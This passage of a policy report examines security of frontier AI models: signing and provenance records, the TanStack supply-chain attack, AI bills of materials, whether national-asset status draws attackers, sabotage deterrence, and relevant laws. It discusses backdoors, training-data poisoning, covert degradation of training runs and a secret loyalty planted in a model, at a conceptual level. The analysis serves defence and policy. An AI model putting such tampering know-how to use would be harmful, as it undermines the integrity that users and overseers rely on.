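*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which more than 20 experts and officials ranked hardware-protected computing fourth among AI security priorities. Products sold today offer more modest protection. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four large vendors, Anthropic and Google, sign the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, so the provider can later confirm which model issued an instruction and that nobody altered it. Third parties cannot yet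 verify the full history themselves. Sharif writes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that no system in commercial use ties each answer to a particular model version and its training data.

### Stolen keys and hijacked releases

All of these checks assume that only the right people can sign. An attack in May 2026 showed two ways this assumption can fail.

On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript tools. The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by SLSA, a framework for rating how far to trust the records of a software build, explains how the attackers got valid signatures. The attackers submitted a proposed code change that made TanStack's automated system run their code, which left poisoned files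 in storage that the real release process also used. The next release loaded those files, and the attackers' code then took an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The records attached to those packages were accurate. They named the correct code repository and the correct release process, because the attackers had used both. A customer who checked for a valid signature from the expected source would have accepted the malware.

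Some news reports said that the packages had met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project replied that they had met only Level 2, and that Level 3 requires a separation between builds that would have blocked this attack. The project has a reputation to protect, but the requirement is explicit. Better monitoring would also have helped, since both runs that published malware ended with an error. Independent rebuilders would have helped too, because they compile the same source code on their own machines and would have got a different file.

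The malware also reached two employees' computers at OpenAI. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, that the attackers took "limited credential material" from some of its internal code repositories. Those repositories contained the certificates that show OpenAI's apps are genuine. OpenAI describes its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted", which need not mean that the attackers copied them. It found no malicious software signed with them and no unauthorised changes to its published software.

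OpenAI replaced the certificates but scheduled the full revocation of the old macOS certificate for 12 June, a month later, because revoking it immediately might have blocked genuine apps. In the meantime, it relied on notarisation, a separate approval that macOS also requires by default, and had arranged to stop new approvals under the old certificate. OpenAI was already introducing controls that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two computers had not yet received them.

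These certificates were for apps, and nothing suggests that any model's signatures were compromised. But someone who stole a model-signing key could publish a poisoned model under the developer's name, and programs that load weights may have no second check like notarisation.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends replacing long-lived signing keys with short-lived certificates. The training system would get a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model, leaving no permanent key to steal from a repository. A public log would record every signature, so the company could spot any it did not authorise. However, the TanStack attackers signed through Sigstore itself, with an identity they stole while a release was running. Short-lived certificates offer little protection against an intruder who already controls the release process, and a state that has broken into an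 AI company might well have that control.

### Bills of materials

A buyer also needs to know what a product contains, for instance whether it is built on a Chinese model. A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The list includes a hash of the model, the hash and origin of each dataset, and any earlier model from which the developer fine-tuned or distilled this one. Following the list is voluntary, and someone preparing a bill of materials without access to the model file can enter its hash as unknown. The group writes that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" to secure the supply chain. In July, CISA and agencies from many other countries updated their general guidance on software bills of materials, which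 also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

Most public models come with too little information to fill in such a list. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. This overstates how much the models disclose, because the tool fills in the basic fields itself and even the worst model scored 47. Only 39% of the models named a dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models, including many obscure ones, and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model.

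Neither figure shows how many companies use bills of materials or demand them from suppliers. The entries are also only claims, and a developer that secretly distilled Claude would be unlikely to list it.

### What records add when nobody can inspect the model

Provenance records reduce the number of people a buyer has to trust, but they cannot make up for the lack of a test that rules out backdoors. If Moonshot's key is safe, a ministry that verifies Moonshot's signature on Kimi K3 no longer has to worry that a stranger uploaded an altered copy. It still has to decide whether it trusts Moonshot and the data Moonshot used.

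Provenance records become more useful after somebody discovers an attack. If a developer learns that one source of data was poisoned, it can look up which training runs used that source and which checkpoints predate its use. A customer, such as a bank, that knows which model version wrote each piece of its software can review the code from the compromised version first.

Signed records might also discourage insiders, because an engineer whose signature is on every change to the data has more reason to fear prosecution.

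Developers of closed models could get some of these benefits without revealing their data. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a single hash computed from the complete list of training documents and the training log. Outsiders would learn practically nothing from the hash, but if the model turned out to be compromised, a government inspector could ask for the records and use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited them since the release. The inspector would still need other evidence, such as results from rerunning parts of the training, to find out whether the records were accurate in the first place.

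## Does national-asset status make models safer or more exposed?

National-asset status makes a model safer if it brings protection faster than it attracts attackers. In the United States, protection is lagging. According to Mehta, OpenAI and Anthropic are still below SL3, and on the public record the government has done more to restrict their models than to protect them. The status probably matters more to saboteurs than to thieves, because a thief wants a model for what it can do, while a saboteur gains more when agencies and armies depend on it.

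### The target argument

An attacker's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the resources spent on the attack and the expected losses from retaliation. Official status may raise the value of success by giving rivals more reason to steal, corrupt or disable a model that a government has called vital. Government protection affects the other terms by making success less likely, attacks more demanding and retaliation more likely.

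National-asset status can make a model safer or more exposed. Suppose a model is worth 100 units to an attacker who has a 30% chance of getting it, so the expected gain before costs is 30. If the status doubles the model's value to the attacker and added protection cuts the chance to 10%, the expected gain falls to 20. If protection cuts the chance only to 20%, the expected gain rises to 40. The break-even point is 15%, half the original chance, because the value has doubled.

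Good protection matters more when attackers have to pay for an attack. If the attack costs 15 units, the attacker's net gain in the first case falls from 15 to 5, because the attacker pays even if the attack fails.

National-asset status can make a model more exposed at first, because a government can designate a model in a day but takes years to construct secure buildings. Suppose a rival tries to steal the model once a year, designation immediately doubles the model's value to the rival from 100 to 200 units, and the chance of success stays at 30% for two years before falling to 10%. The rival's expected gain would be 60 units in each of the first two years and 20 a year afterwards, compared with 30 a year without designation. The cumulative totals would be equal only after eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

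The doubling is the weakest step in the argument. A group of House members wrote, in a letter on Representative Latta's website, that restricted frontier systems become targets "soon after their capabilities are known". On that view, a model's abilities attract the spies, and a Chinese agency can use benchmark results to choose which model to steal, whether or not the US government has named it a national asset.

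Tampering is different, because the value of corrupting a model depends on who uses it. If national-asset status leads to military contracts and use across the civil service, attackers have more to gain from tampering, and it does more harm. Suppose protection cuts the chance of a successful backdoor from 30% to 10%, but wider use makes a successful one five times as harmful. The expected harm then rises by two thirds.

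A secret designation might protect a model without publicizing its status. The NSA's classified threshold could work this way, although a developer's partners and customers would probably figure out which models had crossed it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the exposure of AI projects is useful because it discourages states from seeking dominance through AI. A state that built AI far more capable than people might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it. They reason that rivals would find either outcome intolerable and, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, would sabotage a project before it succeeded. A government that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured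 destruction of nuclear strategy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalating series of attacks. The first is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants follow, and the last step is physical strikes on data centres.

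To illustrate the deterrent with invented numbers, suppose a state's dash for dominance costs 100 units and success is worth 300. If rivals can stop it 20% of the time, the state can expect a net gain of 140. If they can stop it 80% of the time, the state can expect to lose 40. The dash stops being worthwhile once rivals can stop it more than two thirds of the time.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, an AI project close to a breakthrough may look like ordinary activity at any other cluster of chips, especially if the advance comes from a better algorithm. Rivals might miss a real attempt at a breakthrough, or bomb a company that was only training a chatbot. Defenders of the theory can answer that the largest clusters are hard to hide and that information leaks from AI companies. Hendrycks and co-authors also want states to share more information, including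 through inspections, but a state attempting a breakthrough would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors.

Sabotage may also cause only a delay. Developers save checkpoints, so a ruined training run might set them back days or weeks, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys cities. A delay could still be enough if the rival is close behind and can repeat the attack. Destroying the data centre would take much longer to repair, but a physical strike on the territory of a nuclear power might start a war, so the threat may not be credible. Hendrycks and co-authors propose putting data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance, which would reduce the risk of war but not remove it.

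MAIM is also hard to reconcile with good security. SL5 protection would keep out a rival's spies and saboteurs, which would remove the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on for deterrence. Hendrycks and co-authors still want weights kept from terrorists. SL3 could keep terrorists out while leaving models open to sabotage by a rival state, because it should stop criminals but not the leading intelligence agencies. But an agency that can get in to sabotage a model can usually steal it too, so a government that fully accepted MAIM would have to tolerate some theft by its main rival.

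Sabotage could also harm bystanders. A rival that quietly corrupts a model in training cannot be sure the developer will notice before release. Hospitals and banks around the world might then build on a model that a foreign rival had damaged to slow down one government.

### Stuxnet and the Gulf data centres

Stuxnet is the best precedent for covert sabotage of a national technology project. Around 2009 and 2010, it changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, though neither has admitted it.

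Stuxnet's method is close to what Hendrycks and co-authors have in mind, since engineers whose training run kept going slightly wrong might also blame their own mistakes for months. But Stuxnet is poor evidence for deterrence, because Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A secret operation cannot deter anyone until the victim knows about it, and by then the victim can often repair the damage. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. The case is little help in judging the effect of official status, because Natanz was a target for what it could produce, whatever Iran called it.

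Physical attacks on data centres are recent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

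Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can carry on if one fails, and losing two removes much of that protection. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf were disrupted for more than a day. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in September.

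Sources disagree about why Iran attacked the data centers. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned investment in these sites into a loyalty test and then used them for military work. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also said it attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted American military workloads. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent, attributes the attacks to a broader strategy of causing economic pain, which also targeted refineries and tourist attractions. The military explanation supports the argument that national-asset status makes models more exposed, although Iran would have attacked the sites because of how they were used rather than any official label. If the economic explanation is right, other expensive targets, such as hotels, would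 have served Iran's purpose nearly as well.

The strikes are only a moderately close analogy for an attack on a frontier model. They show that a state will bomb data centres in wartime and that repairs take a long time. But the targets were general cloud sites, the war had already begun, and nobody has reported that Iran was trying to stop anyone's AI development.

One Iranian threat came closer to what the theory describes. On 3 April a Revolutionary Guard general released a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Days earlier the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, according to The Next Web (2026). Iran did threaten AI infrastructure, but to deter air strikes rather than a rush to build superintelligence. OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data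 Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded no attack on the campus in early April. By September OpenAI still had not signed a lease there, and Hindustan Times describes the deal as apparently stalled.

The strikes also expose a conflict between protecting a model from bombs and protecting it from spies. Keeping copies of the weights in several places helps the service survive bombing, but guarding against espionage means keeping as few copies as possible.

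### What the state can offer

Some protection can come only from a government. Intelligence agencies can warn a company that a foreign service is interested in one of its engineers, check job applicants against secret files, and lend out hackers who know how states break in. Governments can also threaten retaliation, which no company can do credibly. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should therefore treat laboratory security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

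The help has been slow to arrive. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that, almost two years after Biden's national security memorandum, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that the government's testing centre had no permanent director and was refusing to publish its findings on content manipulation in Chinese models.

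The threat of retaliation deters bombing better than tampering. It was clear within days who had hit Amazon's data centres. If a coding model turned out to have a backdoor, investigators would first have to show that somebody had planted it, and then identify who did. Until they could, the threat of retaliation would be a weak deterrent to a patient state.

### What secrecy costs

State protection usually limits who can see the model, and outside evaluators are among the first to lose access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts and found a standoff in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. The developers' concern is reasonable. The paper lists theft and manipulation of the model among seven risks of outside access, and an attacker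 who hacks an evaluator holding a copy of the weights gains as much as one who hacks the developer.

But keeping the weights from outsiders also makes tampering harder to discover. This would especially help a chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty, since the guards would not stop the executive and outsiders would be the most likely to expose the tampering.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. Independent auditors would work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, examine its information security as well as its models, and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

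National-asset status can also lead companies to lose staff. The June export letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In April, senators asked nine companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many had direct or indirect access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The risk is real and the questions are reasonable, but a company might decide that the safest answer is zero and exclude good engineers who had done nothing wrong, while remaining exposed to spies who are American citizens.

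Allies lose access too, as Anthropic's customers in Europe did in June. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its public standards for restricting models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked whether its approach might push users towards Chinese models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). If it does, a policy meant to protect American models would increase the use of Chinese ones, which Washington trusts least.

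Finally, national-asset status concentrates power. RUSI points out that early-access arrangements can help a company win government contracts and keep competitors out, so a developer may value being a trusted partner more than it minds government intrusion. Officials and a few executives then decide together who gets the best models, and each side has reasons not to embarrass the other.

These drawbacks mostly weaken detection and trust, while the benefits mostly reduce theft. National-asset status therefore makes more sense for a government that fears espionage than for one that fears a corrupted model. A government could improve this trade-off by offering warnings, vetting and test attacks without restricting who may use or examine a model.

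### Four ways to make developers comply

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve AI developers' security. It examines seven American schemes that enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

Under the strictest approach, Congress would pass a law covering every developer above a threshold of computing power. A regulator could inspect sites, run its own test attacks and suspend operations. The baseline controls would roughly match SL3, with tougher goals at SL3 to SL4. One sample rule requires developers to stop sophisticated states from accessing, removing or tampering with weights. It doesn't cover poisoned training data, and neither does the SL1 to SL5 scale.

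The second approach would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. It would bind only companies that want the business, but it would cover the models whose corruption the government has most reason to fear. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can already sell to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to the internal systems where they build the models. An agency may therefore be using a secure server to run a model that was poorly protected during training.

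An industry body could instead certify its own members. Similar bodies exist for electricity grids and card payments, but Mitch and colleagues found that they depend on government-authorised powers to enforce their rules, and the AI industry has no such powers. The last model is voluntary cooperation. Its supporters argue that companies already have strong incentives to behave responsibly, a view that War on the Rocks (2025) describes and rejects. Mitch and colleagues rate the security that voluntary cooperation would achieve as low, compared with high for the law and medium for the procurement rule.

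Their most useful finding is that companies that certify themselves can miss or hide basic security failures. American health regulators relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of the medical privacy rules. When they began checking a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity until auditors in 2019 found missing login protections and unpatched flaws. AI companies have more security staff than a rural clinic, but they have no obvious reason to be more candid about their weaknesses.

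### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, details this requirement. Signatories state which attackers their security is meant to stop, control access to unreleased weights, vet staff who could reach them, and check training data for signs of tampering. They also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. The code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, but attackers may still have reason to tamper with a weaker model if enough people use it.

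California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The law therefore covers tampering, but it sets no minimum standard. It fines developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published promises. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy copying a model if no one was hurt.

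The American defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that supply it with AI, covering risks including insiders, theft, data poisoning and tampering. As written, this is the most balanced of the laws, but it applies only to the Pentagon's suppliers. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still pending in August, when one congressman, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

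In the autumn Khanna also wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to obtain weights and for details of the companies' defences, according to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The article mentions no question about tampering. The companies don't have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, but their replies could provide the figures the debate lacks.

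| Measure | Whom it binds | On theft | On tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards (proposal by Mitch and colleagues) | Developers above a computing threshold | Keep sophisticated states from taking weights | Keep them from altering weights |
| Authorisation for federal use (proposal) | Developers that sell to agencies | Stricter controls for more sensitive uses | The same controls, aimed at the integrity of models in government use |
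| Industry certification (proposal) | Companies that join | Whatever members agree | Whatever members agree |
| Voluntary cooperation (proposal) | Nobody | Shared warnings, standards and test attacks | The same, if companies want it |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market; the code binds only signatories | Adequate protection, with listed controls on weights | Code adds checks on training data |
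| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Publish how they prevent transfer of weights | Publish how they prevent modification |
| US defence act of 2025 | Pentagon AI suppliers | Framework must address it | Framework must address it, including data poisoning |
| Khanna's letter | Nobody | Asks for known attempts and defences | No question reported |

None of these laws specifies how sure a developer must be that a finished model has no backdoor. That is understandable, because nobody can test a frontier model well enough to be sure. Legislators could still require measures that developers can take now, such as keeping tamper-evident records of training data and having two people approve each release. They could also require developers to report any tampering they find, even if nobody has been hurt.

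### Evidence that would decide it

Attack data would test the argument that national-asset status makes a model a target. The NSA could compare models just above its threshold with models just below it, which should be about equally attractive to thieves apart from their status. If serious attempts rose only against the models above the threshold, and only after their status became known, the status itself would be drawing attackers.

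Raw counts of detected attacks could mislead, because a company that gets government help will also detect more of the attacks it was already suffering. Placing identical decoy files at several companies would make the counts easier to compare, since an attempt on a decoy is easy to spot regardless of how good the company's other monitoring is. Khanna's questions would provide a baseline if companies included dates in their answers and he added a question about tampering.

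Protection is easier to measure. Government hackers could test a developer's defences by attacking it before it receives any help and again a year later, with the same budget and time. A fall in their success rate from 30% to 10% would outweigh a doubling of the model's value to thieves, but a fall to 25% would not. The developer could also record how many outside evaluators had access to the weights that year and how many foreign engineers left.

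No experiment can settle whether the threat of sabotage deters states from racing for dominance. War games with serving officials might show whether they could recognise such an attempt and would be willing to sabotage it, although people take more risks in games than in office. Better evidence would come from archives or officials' memoirs showing that a government slowed a project because it feared sabotage.
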